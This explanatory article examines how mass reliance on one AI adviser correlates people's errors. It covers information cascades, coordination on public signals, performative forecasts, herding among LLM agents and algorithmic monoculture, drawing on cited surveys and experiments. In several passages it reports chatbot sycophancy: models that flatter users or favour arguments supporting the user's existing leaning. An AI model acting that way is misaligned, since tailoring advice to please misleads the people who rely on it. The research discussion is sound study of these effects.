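# When many people rely on the same AI for advice: effects on herding, incentives and other sources of knowledge

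## What it means for an AI system to be a shared authority

A shared authority is a source that many people consult on the same questions and whose answers most of them follow. Medical guidelines and central bank forecasts have long served this role in their own fields. Since 2022, chatbots such as ChatGPT, built on large language models, have served it in many fields at once. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists now study what happens to a group's knowledge when its members defer to one such system, meaning they adopt its answer in place of their own judgment or give it most of the weight.

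Suppose a million borrowers must choose this year between a fixed and a variable mortgage rate, and they all ask the same model. The right choice depends mostly on one number, the average interest rate over the next five years. The scale is realistic, since OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health alone.

Each borrower also has a private signal, which is evidence that no one else has. One, for example, works for a builder and has seen orders dwindle. The model's forecast is a public signal because everyone sees the same one. Both kinds of signal contain errors. A signal's precision is one divided by the variance of its error, so halving the size of the errors quadruples the precision. The borrowers' own mistakes mostly have separate causes and point in different directions, but a mistake in the model's forecast reaches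 everyone who relied on it. Their errors then become correlated, meaning that they tend to occur together.

How far an AI system is a shared authority depends on how many people consult it, how much weight they give its answers, and how similar its answers are across users. Near-universal use changes little if people ignore the answers. Heavy reliance can ruin an individual, but it does little to correlate a group's errors if each user gets an answer with different mistakes.

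### Why deferring pays for one person

Suppose a borrower's own guess has a typical error (standard deviation) of 2 percentage points, and the model's forecast has a typical error of 1 point. The errors are independent, normally distributed and average zero. If she puts weight w on the forecast and 1 − w on her own guess, the variance of the combined estimate is w² + 4(1 − w)², which is smallest at w = 0.8.

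In general, each source gets weight in proportion to its precision. Her precision is 1/4 and the model's is 1, so the weights are 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 and 1/1.25 = 0.8. If she guessed 6% and the model forecasts 4%, she should settle on 4.4%. Precisions add, so the blend has a precision of 1.25 and a typical error of 0.89 points. That is less than half her error alone and slightly less than the error she would get by copying the model.

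In this case, a careful person would defer to the AI. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) treats this as a central obstacle to research on over-reliance, because if following AI advice is usually rational, the fact that people follow it does not show that anything has gone wrong.

The result holds only if the borrower knows roughly how precise the model is and the model's error is independent of hers. The errors are not independent if the system is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with and flatter its user. If its forecast shifts toward the view she typed in, she counts her own guess twice.

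### What the individual calculation leaves out

Her calculation leaves out the other 999,999 borrowers. They have all made the same calculation, and each of them now has 80% of the same error.

| | Nobody asks the model | Everybody asks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical error of one borrower | 2.00 points | 0.89 points |
| Correlation between two borrowers' errors | 0 | 0.8 |
| Typical error of the average of all million estimates | 0.002 points | 0.80 points |
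| Borrowers who underestimate by 2 points or more, on average | 159,000 | 12,700 |
| Chance that more than half underestimate by 2 points or more | practically zero | about 1 in 160 |

Each borrower is much better off and far less likely to make a bad mistake, but the bad mistakes now happen together. A lender can plan for 159,000 borrowers who underestimated future rates, because that number hardly varies. It is harder to plan for a number that is usually close to zero but exceeds 500,000 about once in 160 such questions.

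Relying on the same model also makes the average of people's estimates less accurate. Averaging a million estimates cancels their independent errors but leaves a shared error in place. This matters for market prices, elections and anything else that combines separate judgments. The average would be most accurate if each borrower gave the model a weight of about four in a million.

No borrower has a reason to ignore the model, because doing so would more than double her own typical error and barely move the average. Universal deference is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their own choice while the others keep theirs. When a borrower defers, the group loses her independent information. That loss is an externality, an effect on others that she does not take into account. This case differs from an information cascade, where people rationally drop their private signals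 to follow what is already publicly known, because here nobody has copied anybody else.

The example makes the group look better informed than it would be, because it treats the borrowers' guesses as independent when real borrowers read the same newspapers and share habits of thought. With these numbers, if the errors of any two borrowers already had a correlation above 1/6, asking the model would improve even the group's average. Whether a shared authority makes a group worse informed therefore depends on what it replaces, which is an empirical question.

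In a large group whose errors are otherwise independent, the typical size of the shared error is the product of four quantities: the fraction of people who consult the model, the weight they give it, the square root of the correlation between the errors in different users' answers, and the model's own typical error. If only half the borrowers consult the model, the shared error falls by half, from 0.80 points to 0.40. If personalised answers halve the correlation, the shared error falls only to 0.57, because it depends on the square root of the correlation.

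### How many people ask

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February, found that 49% of Americans use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and that 24% use them daily. ChatGPT reaches 44% of adults, Gemini 24% and Copilot 17%. Switching to a rival removes the shared error only to the extent that the rival makes different mistakes. People also get AI answers without using a chatbot, as 60% read the AI summaries above search results. Worldwide, ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February, according to an OpenAI figure cited in Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026).

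Estimates of how many people use AI for health advice depend on how the question is asked. In Pew's February survey, 20% of adults used chatbots for medical advice. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, listed eight specific reasons in a June survey and found that 34% of adults had used a chatbot for at least one. A quarter of all adults used one to work out what was causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. The longer list probably explains much of the gap. Few people seem to have replaced health professionals with AI so far. In a poll by KFF, a health policy organisation, about 8 in 10 adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year and about 3 in 10 from AI (cited in The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice*, 2026).

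Many people use chatbots, but few trust them very much. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 British adults. On health, 67% trusted chatbots at least somewhat, but only 18% trusted them very much. Chatbots ranked below experts, online search, and friends and family, and above newspapers, television and social media. These figures probably overstate trust in the country as a whole, because 93% of this online sample had used a chatbot, against 58% in an Ipsos survey for the BBC, and regular users are much more trusting than others. American users seem even less trusting. Healthcare Dive reports a Pew finding from April 2026 that only 18% rated health chatbots as extremely or very accurate, while nearly half found them very convenient.

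Enock and Margetts suggest that the two fit together because people may choose a source they trust enough and can always reach over one they trust more but cannot easily reach. If so, stated trust is a poor guide to how much weight people actually give an answer, and measuring that weight requires experiments.

### How much weight they give the answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In their first experiment, 359 people solved seven puzzles that each had an obvious but wrong answer, and 238 of them could open a chat with a GPT-4o assistant. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the correct answer on some puzzles and the obvious wrong one on others, at random. People who opened the chat followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

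Those two percentages exclude the nearly half of trials in which people never asked the assistant. Over all trials, participants without the assistant got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Participants who had it got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They were also more confident than participants without it (77% against 65%), although about half of the assistant's answers were false.

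On average, then, the assistant did no harm, since the two accuracy figures average about 51%. But Shaw and Nave randomized whether the advice was right or wrong separately for each participant, whereas a shared authority would give everyone the same answer. If a thousand such people asked one model about the same puzzle, about 710 would solve it if the model was right and about 315 if it was wrong. The average of the two cases would still be about 51%, but the group's result would differ by about 40 percentage points between them.

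People can reject wrong advice more often under the right conditions. In a third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. The rejection rate for wrong advice rose from 20% to 42%. Because the experiment introduced pay and feedback together, it can't show how much each contributed.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of feedback. Participants discussed five questions with an assistant. In one experiment, the assistant argued for the wrong answer to the last question, which the participant had already answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. Among people who had learned the correct answer after each earlier conversation, 67% accepted the wrong answer from an assistant that had always been right before, and 21%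 accepted it from one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that chance could explain.

This bears on the first assumption behind precision weighting. People began with high trust and lowered it only when they saw evidence of error, so without feedback they had no working estimate of the assistant's precision. The mortgage borrower has to wait five years for that feedback. In a further experiment, AI advisers won agreement in 83% of conversations and human advisers in 65%. All of these results call for some caution because Jones and colleagues instructed the assistants to argue for an assigned answer, which puts more pressure on people than ordinary advice does.

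The weight people give an AI's advice also depends on things unrelated to accuracy. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar gave 477 people false health information from a chatbot, including the claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that a more conversational style made the false information more credible. A warning icon did not help. Only the people who clicked a button to check the answer became more sceptical, and nearly half clicked the button when checking was optional.

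A November 2026 experiment found, by contrast, that people rated an AI adviser highly but its advice had no detectable effect on their decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person, and some with nobody. They rated the AI as clearly more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers. Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none, and the differences were not statistically significant.

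With about 150 people in each group, the comparison between AI advice and no advice gave only weak evidence of no effect. The simpler explanation for this result may be that the advice in the donation chats seldom involved a large change. Precision weighting could also explain it, since a person's private signal about what she wants to do with her own money is far better than any model's. But in that case, AI advice should have less effect on questions of preference than on questions with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between the two when they tested AI advice on thirty kinds of decision, from forecasting the stock market to sharing money with a stranger.

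### How alike the answers are

When Maier and colleagues asked the model the donation question directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity 20 times out of 20. In live conversations with participants, its suggestions averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers', and varied widely (a standard deviation of £18.40) as it adapted to each user's starting point. Repeating one bare prompt will therefore overstate how similar AI answers are, at least on questions like this one.

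Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, with 1,500 participants, suggests that an AI can bring people's views closer together even when it favors what each person already thinks, so sycophancy may not protect a group from shared error. Participants said which way they were leaning on a decision, and some then chatted with an AI before choosing. The AI was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Even so, the chats narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the gap to widen.

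So answers can push everyone toward a common point even when they flatter each user differently. Some of that convergence was good, because accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations on the questions with a right answer. But an outside observer can't tell from convergence alone whether people have settled on the truth or on a shared mistake.

Identical answers also do not always meet users' needs. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), a study of 15,555 real health conversations in four countries of the Global South, points out that the same advice can be harmless for one user and dangerous for another because of private information, such as a pregnancy or a second medicine. In most of the harmful cases, the user had supplied this information earlier in the conversation history, but the model's answer did not account for it.

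## Herding and coordination: why a common source gets too much weight

Weighting each source by its precision suits a person who sees only her own evidence and the AI's answer, and who cares only about being right. Most people can also see what others have chosen, and many have a reason to choose the same thing. Either condition can give a common source more influence than is good for the group, even if everyone reasons well.

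### How a cascade starts

In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee published a model of how sensible people come to ignore their own evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) reached the same conclusion with a simpler model in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*.

Suppose homeowners decide one after another whether to buy a new type of heat pump, which is equally likely to be a good buy or a bad one. Each has a private signal, such as a talk with an installer, that points to the right answer 70% of the time. Each also sees what the earlier homeowners decided, but not why. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

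The first homeowner follows her own signal, so her choice reveals it. Suppose she buys. The second homeowner also buys if his signal is favourable, and tosses a coin if it is unfavourable, because the two signals then cancel. Suppose both have bought and the third homeowner's signal is unfavourable. Two purchases in a row are about three times as likely if the heat pump is good as if it is bad (59.5% against 19.5%), while an unfavourable signal is only 2.3 times as likely if the heat pump is bad as if it is good. Combining the two, she puts the chance that the heat pump is good at 57%, so she buys.

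She would also have bought with a favourable signal, so the fourth homeowner learns nothing from her purchase. He and everyone after him face the same choice on the same evidence as she did, which is called an information cascade. If the first two homeowners choose differently, their signals cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first, but that happens only 21% of the time. After four people, a cascade has begun in about 96% of cases.

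The cascade is right with probability 0.595/(0.595 + 0.195), or 75.3%, so about 25% of cascades settle on the wrong answer. A thousand homeowners, each with her own piece of evidence, end up barely more accurate than one homeowner alone. If they could see each other's signals, the majority signal among the first hundred would be wrong less than once in 50,000 times. The evidence is wasted because of an externality, since no homeowner considers what her choice could teach those who choose after her.

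The 25% figure assumes that people who are torn flip a coin. If they trust their own signal instead, the share of wrong cascades drops to about 16%, because the second choice then always reveals new evidence. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of the field by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), describes a similar benefit from overconfidence. A person who overrates her own evidence acts on it more often, so those who come later learn from her.

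Cascades also depend on coarse choices. Anyone who knows the forecast and the weights the mortgage borrower used can work back from her final estimate of 4.4% to her own guess of 6%. If others see only whether she took the fixed or the variable rate, they lose most of that information. When choices respond smoothly to evidence, later people keep learning from them. Banerjee's model is an exception. People in it can pick any point on a line but are rewarded only for picking exactly the right one, so someone who sees another person's pick does better to copy it than to adjust it slightly.

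### Adding an AI that everyone consults

Now suppose every homeowner asks the same AI, which is right 80% of the time and gives them all the same answer. The first homeowner's signal points to the opposite answer. The odds are 4 to 1 for the AI's answer based on its record and 7 to 3 against it based on her signal. Together these give a 63% chance that the AI is right, so she follows it. The second homeowner learns nothing from her choice and also follows the AI, as does everybody else.

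Averaged over many such questions, wrong decisions fall from about 25% to 20%, an improvement for most homeowners. But their choices no longer reveal any private evidence, so the thousandth homeowner knows no more than the first.

Errors also spread further with a shared AI. Cascades without one are local, and Bikhchandani and colleagues offered their 1992 model partly to explain why people conform within a community while communities differ. In a thousand towns whose residents see only the choices made in their own town, roughly 250 towns would settle on the wrong answer without the AI, and the other 750 would show by example that something else works. With the AI, all thousand towns would settle on the same answer, which would be wrong one time in five.

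An AI that is only slightly more accurate than people's own evidence makes most of them worse off. If it is right 72% of the time, each homeowner still follows it, because their own signal is right only 70% of the time. The first two gain two percentage points of accuracy. Everyone from the third onward loses, because they would otherwise have learned from their predecessors and been right at least 74% of the time. People late in the line benefit only if the AI is right more than 75.3% of the time. If homeowners follow their own signals when the evidence is evenly balanced, that threshold rises to 84.5%, and even the AI that is right 80% of the time makes people late in the line less accurate. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude more generally that better information for early movers makes them drop their private signals sooner, and that this can outweigh the direct benefit.

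Changing the order in which people speak can preserve some of the evidence that would otherwise be lost. The survey notes that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, so that junior judges gave their views before hearing the most respected ones. Similarly, people could commit to an answer before consulting an AI, but this helps the group only if others can see those first answers.

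### What ends a herd

A cascade rests on very little evidence however many people join it, because a million homeowners who follow the AI add no information to its one answer. New public information can therefore break the cascade easily. If the AI is right 80% of the time, a contrary report that is right only 64% of the time is enough to make people act on their own signals again. A more accurate AI makes the cascade harder to break. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the report must be right about 90% of the time.

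Even occasional reports of this kind help a lot. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated what happens when private signals are right 75% of the time and an independent signal of the same quality occasionally becomes public. Without releases, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of one release per thousand people raises that to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%. The releases have to be independent of what came before, so a second query to the same model doesn't qualify.

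Strong private evidence can also end a wrong herd. In the example, a homeowner whose own signal is right more than 80% of the time will follow it over the AI's advice. In *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (1996 working paper, final version 2000), Smith and Sørensen proved that herds can be permanently wrong only if there is a limit to how strong private signals can get. Without a limit, someone eventually has evidence strong enough to go against the herd. People who see her do this can infer that her evidence is strong, since weak evidence would not have changed her choice.

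"Eventually" may be a long time, though. The survey points out that a world where very strong signals are extremely rare looks just like one where they don't exist. The theorem is more reassuring for questions where many people have decisive evidence, such as whether a road is closed, than for questions where few do, such as the average interest rate over the next five years.

Imitation does not always destroy information. *Informative Imitation* (Antić and Pei, 2026) studies a choice between a safe option and a risky one, where some people know whether the risky option is good and the rest see only the last few choices. Suppose half of all people would take the risky option regardless, because it has little downside for them, and the other half want it only if it is good. One person in five knows the truth, and everyone sees the last two choices. If the uninformed people in the second group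 never copy, two risky choices in a row are 1.44 times as likely when the option is good as when it is bad. If they always copy, two risky choices in a row are 1.6 times as likely when the option is good.

More copying makes the herd a better guide because it makes runs of risky choices longer. An informed person who wants only a good option continues a run only if the option is good, so a long run probably includes several such people. Antić and Pei show that, when the model has more than one equilibrium, the one with the most imitation is at least as good as any other for every type of person. But more copying can make the herd a worse guide when people learn that the option exists only by seeing others take it, most would take it readily, and few are informed.

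This result comes from a steady supply of people who know the truth and act on it regardless of the crowd. The homeowners who all follow the AI have no such people among them. Whether copying an AI's users is informative depends on how many of them still have good evidence of their own and use it.

### Wanting to match other people

In the cascade model, people care what others do only as evidence, but often they also care for other reasons. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, analyse this case, in which a shared source gets extra weight even if nobody can observe anyone else's choice.

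Suppose the café owners of a large city set the price of a coffee for next year. Each wants a price that suits next year's costs, and each also wants to stay close to the other cafés. Call the price that suits costs T. All the owners see the same AI estimate of it, y, with precision a. Each also has her own estimate, x, with precision b, and the errors are independent. The number r, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the wish to match. An owner's best price is then

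price = (1 − r) × (her estimate of T) + r × (her estimate of the average price).

To find the equilibrium, suppose that all the other owners put weight w on the AI's estimate and 1 − w on their own. Their private errors cancel in a large city, so the average price is wy + (1 − w)T. The owner knows y but has to estimate T, and precision weighting gives her (ay + bx)/(a + b). Putting both into the rule above, her price becomes

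price = rwy + (1 − rw) × (ay + bx)/(a + b).

Her own estimate x therefore gets weight (1 − rw)b/(a + b). In equilibrium she weighs the two sources as everybody else does, so this has to equal 1 − w. Solving for w gives

w = a/(a + b(1 − r)).

With r = 0, this is ordinary precision weighting. A stronger wish to match others has the same effect as making private evidence less precise. If both sources are equally precise (a = b = 1) and r = 0.5, the AI's estimate gets a weight of 2/3 instead of 1/2. In the mortgage example, where the AI was four times as precise as the borrower, the same r would raise the weight from 0.80 to 0.89.

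An owner who thinks only about costs gives two equally precise sources half the weight each. But the AI's estimate also helps her predict the other owners' prices, because they have seen it too. If she expects them to give it half the weight, her best weight is 0.625. If she expects them to use 0.625, her best weight rises to 0.656, and repeating this reasoning brings it closer and closer to 2/3.

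The extra weight reduces accuracy. An owner's expected squared error rises from 0.50 to 0.56, and the typical error of the city's average price rises from 0.50 to 0.67. Morris and Shin count this as a pure loss because, in their model, each owner's gain from staying near the crowd is offset by losses to the others. Where matching is useful to everyone, as with a common technical standard, the extra weight also has a benefit. Where people want to differ from the crowd, as on congested roads and in some kinds of trading, they give the public signal less weight than its precision warrants.

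### When better public information does harm

The best-known result in the paper is that a more precise public signal can make people less accurate. The expected squared error in equilibrium is

(a + b(1 − r)²)/(a + b(1 − r))².

The table sets the precision of private signals at 1 and the wish to match at r = 0.75.

| Precision of the public signal | Weight its precision alone would justify | Weight in equilibrium | Expected squared error |
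| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no signal) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.22 |

People give the public signal three times the weight its accuracy justifies because everyone else has seen it, and this does damage when the signal is poor. In general, a small improvement in the public signal raises the expected error if a/b is less than (2r − 1)(1 − r). This can happen only if r is above 1/2, meaning people care more about matching each other than about being right.

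Many readers took this as a warning to central banks against saying too much. Svensson (2006) replied in a comment with the same main title, *Social Value of Public Information*, that the model supports openness. The expression (2r − 1)(1 − r) is never larger than 1/8, so improving the public signal can do harm only if that signal's error variance is more than eight times that of one person's private signal, which makes its typical error nearly three times as large. Svensson thought this very unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on collecting and analysing data than any private forecaster. He also showed that a public signal as precise as the private ones is always better than none.

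The same reply applies to much AI advice. A layperson who asks about a drug interaction or a tax rule rarely has private evidence eight times as precise as the answer. The conditions for harm are more likely to hold among specialists, whose information about their own cases may be much more precise than a general model's answers.

In their 2006 response, *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted Svensson's conclusions but added two qualifications. First, a public signal is better than none only if its precision exceeds b(2r − 1), where b is the precision of private information and r is the strength of the wish to match others. This threshold is close to b when the wish to match is very strong. At r = 0.95, it is 90% of b. Second, the original model assumes that public and private errors are independent, which fails when a flawed conventional wisdom has shaped both.

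They give an example in which people's own estimates contain a common error, and a central bank can publish one of two figures. The more precise figure has half the error variance of the other but shares the common error, while the less precise one is independent of it. With r = 0.5, people's expected squared error is 0.39 if the bank publishes the more precise figure and 0.35 if it publishes the other. Svensson objected that the bank would probably be less exposed to the common error than the example assumes, and with his preferred number, publishing the more precise figure gives the smaller expected error. An AI's exposure could be large, since a language model learns from many of the texts that its users have read. The exposure differs from question to question, and neither side's example shows how large it is.

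Svensson's defence also concerns how far individuals are from the truth. Morris and Shin note that someone who cares about the average choice of a large group would want people to rely mainly on their private signals, as in the mortgage example. With independent private errors, the squared error of the average is a/(a + b(1 − r))². This error is zero without a public signal, rises as the signal becomes more precise until a = b(1 − r), and then falls. A public signal can therefore make the average less accurate even when people have no strong wish to match each other and the source is not unusually poor.

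In the laboratory, people give public signals more weight than their precision justifies, but less than equilibrium theory predicts. Cornand and Heinemann (2015), in *Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information*, summarise an experiment they had published the year before. Participants were paired at random and paid for choosing a number close to both an unknown target and their partner's number. Each participant received two equally precise hints, one private and one that their partner also saw. When pay depended only on closeness to the target, participants gave the hints equal weight. As pay depended more on matching their partner, they shifted weight to the shared hint, but significantly less than the theory predicts.

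Their behaviour fits people who take only one step of strategic thinking. They realise that their partner has also seen the common hint, but not that their partner has realised the same about them. In the café example, they would give the common hint a weight of about 0.625 rather than 0.667. Cornand and Heinemann show that if everyone in the Morris and Shin model reasons this way, a more precise public signal always makes people more accurate. If people take a further step, a more precise signal can make them less accurate, but only when r is above about 0.6.

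This is good evidence against the strongest version of the worry. It is less informative about AI advice, because the participants knew how precise each hint was. People who overrate an AI's accuracy will give it too much weight even if they aren't thinking strategically.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

So far, the right answer has not changed as people tried to find it. But when many people act on a forecast, they can change the outcome it predicts. In the café example, an AI estimate that is one point too high raises the average price by two thirds of a point. If the AI were forecasting the average price, the price would therefore move most of the way toward its mistaken forecast.

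The computer scientist Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave a general account of this in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a forecast performatively stable if it is the best forecast for the world that results from publishing it. Such a forecast is a mathematical fixed point, a value that a rule leaves unchanged.

House prices make a simple example. Suppose prices in a city would rise by 2% next year if nobody saw a forecast. Each percentage point in a widely followed forecast adds half a point to the actual rise, because buyers hurry to get in first. The rule is

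actual rise = 2 + 0.5 × forecast.

If the AI forecasts 2%, prices rise by 3%. If its developers retrain it on that outcome and it forecasts 3% the following year, prices rise by 3.5%. With further retraining, the forecasts converge on 4%, where the forecast is exactly right. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges under certain technical conditions if outcomes respond weakly enough to the forecast. If each extra percentage point in the forecast added more than one point to the actual rise, the forecasts would diverge instead.

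The size of the response depends on how many people use the same forecaster. If only one buyer in a hundred followed it, and the response shrank in proportion, the stable forecast would be 2.01% and the feedback would be too small to worry about. A forecaster that many people share has to account for its own effect on the market, which a consultant with a few clients can ignore.

Feedback also makes the AI's forecasts look more accurate than they are. A forecast of 4% looks perfect, although half of the rise happens only because people believed it. If the AI wrongly forecasts 8%, prices rise by 6%. The forecast then appears to be off by only 2 points, although it was 6 points above what would have happened without it. Users who judge the AI by its past accuracy will then overestimate its precision and give it more weight, which strengthens the feedback further. Morris and colleagues describe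 a similar problem for central banks, which watch markets for information about the economy: the better a bank gets at steering the market's beliefs, the more the market reflects only the bank's own views.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that a stable forecast need not be the most accurate one. A forecaster can sometimes reduce its errors by publishing a forecast that makes easily predicted outcomes more likely. Accuracy alone is therefore not enough to judge a forecaster with this much influence.

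### Herding among AI agents

AI agents increasingly act on the choices of other AI agents, so cascades can form among them too. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2026 experiment that tested this with 13 language models and 168,480 agents.

The design copies Music Lab, a 2006 online study in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs, with or without seeing how often others had downloaded them. For the AI agents, the songs were 48 newly generated ones that consisted only of titles and lyrics. Each agent received a persona with its own musical tastes, picked four titles, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. All agents in a population ran on the same model.

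The researchers ran 17 separate "worlds" for each model. In one, 1,440 agents could not see each other's choices, which gave a measure of each song's own appeal. In eight others, 720 agents acted in turn and saw how many recommendations each song already had, with the songs listed in random order. The last eight worlds also showed the counts but listed the most recommended songs first.

In all 13 models, visible counts shifted the recommendations away from what the agents chose independently. Hashemi and colleagues measured this gap with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The average gap was about nine times that of the human participants in Music Lab when songs were in random order, and about four times when popular songs came first.

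Chance differences in early choices had lasting effects. In all 13 models, when popular songs were listed first, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its own appeal did. When the order was random, this was true in 12 of the 13 models. Among humans, it was true only when popular songs were listed first.

The human cascades tended to correct themselves. Hashemi and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each world and found that popularity among humans had moved closer to the songs' independent appeal in 15 of 16 worlds. Among the AI agents, popularity moved closer in some worlds and further away in others, and the average change was close to zero when popular songs were listed first.

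Models that reason step by step before answering herded much less than those that do not, and models with higher scores on a general index of capability diverged less from independent judgment. GPT-5 came close to the human benchmark when popular songs came first, while the small Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far. This suggests that stronger models would herd less on a task like this one. But even the less susceptible models did not reliably correct their cascades.

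The comparison with humans is rough, because the people in Music Lab listened to different songs, could sample as many as they liked and downloaded songs instead of recommending them. Hashemi and colleagues say that only a matched experiment with people could rule out these differences as the cause. Position on the list also swayed people more than it swayed the agents, so the comparison may exaggerate how much people followed the counts themselves.

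Taste in songs has no right answer either, so the experiment measures influence rather than error. Some of that influence is sensible, because an agent that has seen only titles can learn something from the choices of agents that have read the lyrics, just as the third homeowner learns from the first two.

The comparison between a model's own worlds does not depend on the human data. With the same songs and procedure, the same model arrived at different favourites depending on who happened to go first. An AI adviser that ranks products or articles by such counts would recommend one of these accidental favourites to all its users.

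## When competitors rely on the same AI: hiring, traffic and trading

When users compete for something scarce, an AI's answer loses value as more of their rivals get it, even if the answer is correct. If an AI recommends the same engineer to two firms, for example, only one of them can hire her. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for a market in which many decision makers use the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a whole region's harvest if every field holds the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a monoculture can leave competitors worse off even without a sudden failure of this kind.

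### Two firms and one ranking

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or with an algorithm available to both firms. The two firms' recruiters make independent errors. The algorithm is more accurate than either firm's recruiters, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

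Suppose three people apply for a job and only one of them, the star, would be any good at it. A firm's recruiters rank her first 50% of the time, and the algorithm ranks her first 60% of the time. With either method, when she isn't ranked first, she is equally likely to be ranked second or third.

| | Firm A hires the star | Firm B hires the star | Either firm hires her |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
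| Both use their own recruiters | 40.6% | 40.6% | 81.3% |
| A uses the algorithm, B its recruiters | 47.5% | 37.5% | 85.0% |
| Both use the algorithm | 40.0% | 40.0% | 80.0% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore adopt it, and each ends up slightly less likely to hire the star than if the algorithm had never existed.

The loss falls on whichever firm hires second. If both firms use the algorithm, the second gets the algorithm's second choice, who is the star 20% of the time. Its own recruiters would have found the star 25% of the time, because they often rank her highly when the algorithm does not. But neither firm knows in advance whether it will hire first or second, and the 10 percentage points a firm gains from the algorithm when it hires first outweigh the 5 it loses when it hires second.

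With these recruiters, adopting the algorithm leaves the firms worse off if it ranks the star first between 55.6% and 62.5% of the time. Below that range, only one firm has a reason to adopt it. Above that range, the algorithm is accurate enough to leave both firms better off.

Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a puzzle about roads that the mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968. Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a city each morning by one of two routes. Each route combines a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes, with a narrow road, which takes one minute for every hundred drivers on it. The drivers split evenly, and each trip takes 65 minutes. The city then opens an instant shortcut between the two narrow roads. A narrow road never takes more than 40 minutes, so every driver now uses both of them, and the trip takes 80 minutes. No driver can do better by switching alone, since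 a trip on one of the original routes would now take 85 minutes.

Each driver who takes the shortcut saves herself time but makes everyone else's trip slightly longer. Adopting the algorithm has a similar externality. If firm B already uses it, firm A gains 2.5 percentage points by switching to it, and B loses 7.5.

The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, for recruiters of any accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would adopt even though it leaves them worse off in total. The first condition is that when two equally accurate independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the second candidate on the same list. The second is that the firm that hires second does better when the firm that hires first uses a less accurate ranking.

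The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the recruiters. A firm whose rival uses it would rather use its own recruiters, because a second opinion helps when the rival has already taken the algorithm's first choice. Suppose the algorithm's accuracy then rises until the firm does equally well with either method against that rival. The firm would do better if the rival went back to its less accurate recruiters, so both firms would gain by going back together. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, each firm strictly prefers to adopt it, but both are still worse off than if they had both used recruiters.

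Several standard models of ranking errors satisfy the conditions, but some, such as the Plackett–Luce model, do not. In that model, sharing a ranking does no harm, and every firm should use the most accurate one.

The losses in the paper's examples are small. In one with three candidates, the total quality of the people hired falls by about 4%. In another with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets an average quality of 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. Firms could easily miss a loss of that size.

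### A ceiling on the loss

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) later worked out how large the loss can get. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) The price of anarchy is the best total the firms could achieve by coordinating, divided by the worst total they can reach in equilibrium. In the example above, the best total is 85, when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses its recruiters, and the worst equilibrium total is 80, so the ratio is about 1.06.

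The paper proves that the ratio never exceeds 2, no matter how many firms there are or how many rankings they can choose from. The main condition is that each ranking must be at least as likely to order any two candidates correctly as incorrectly.

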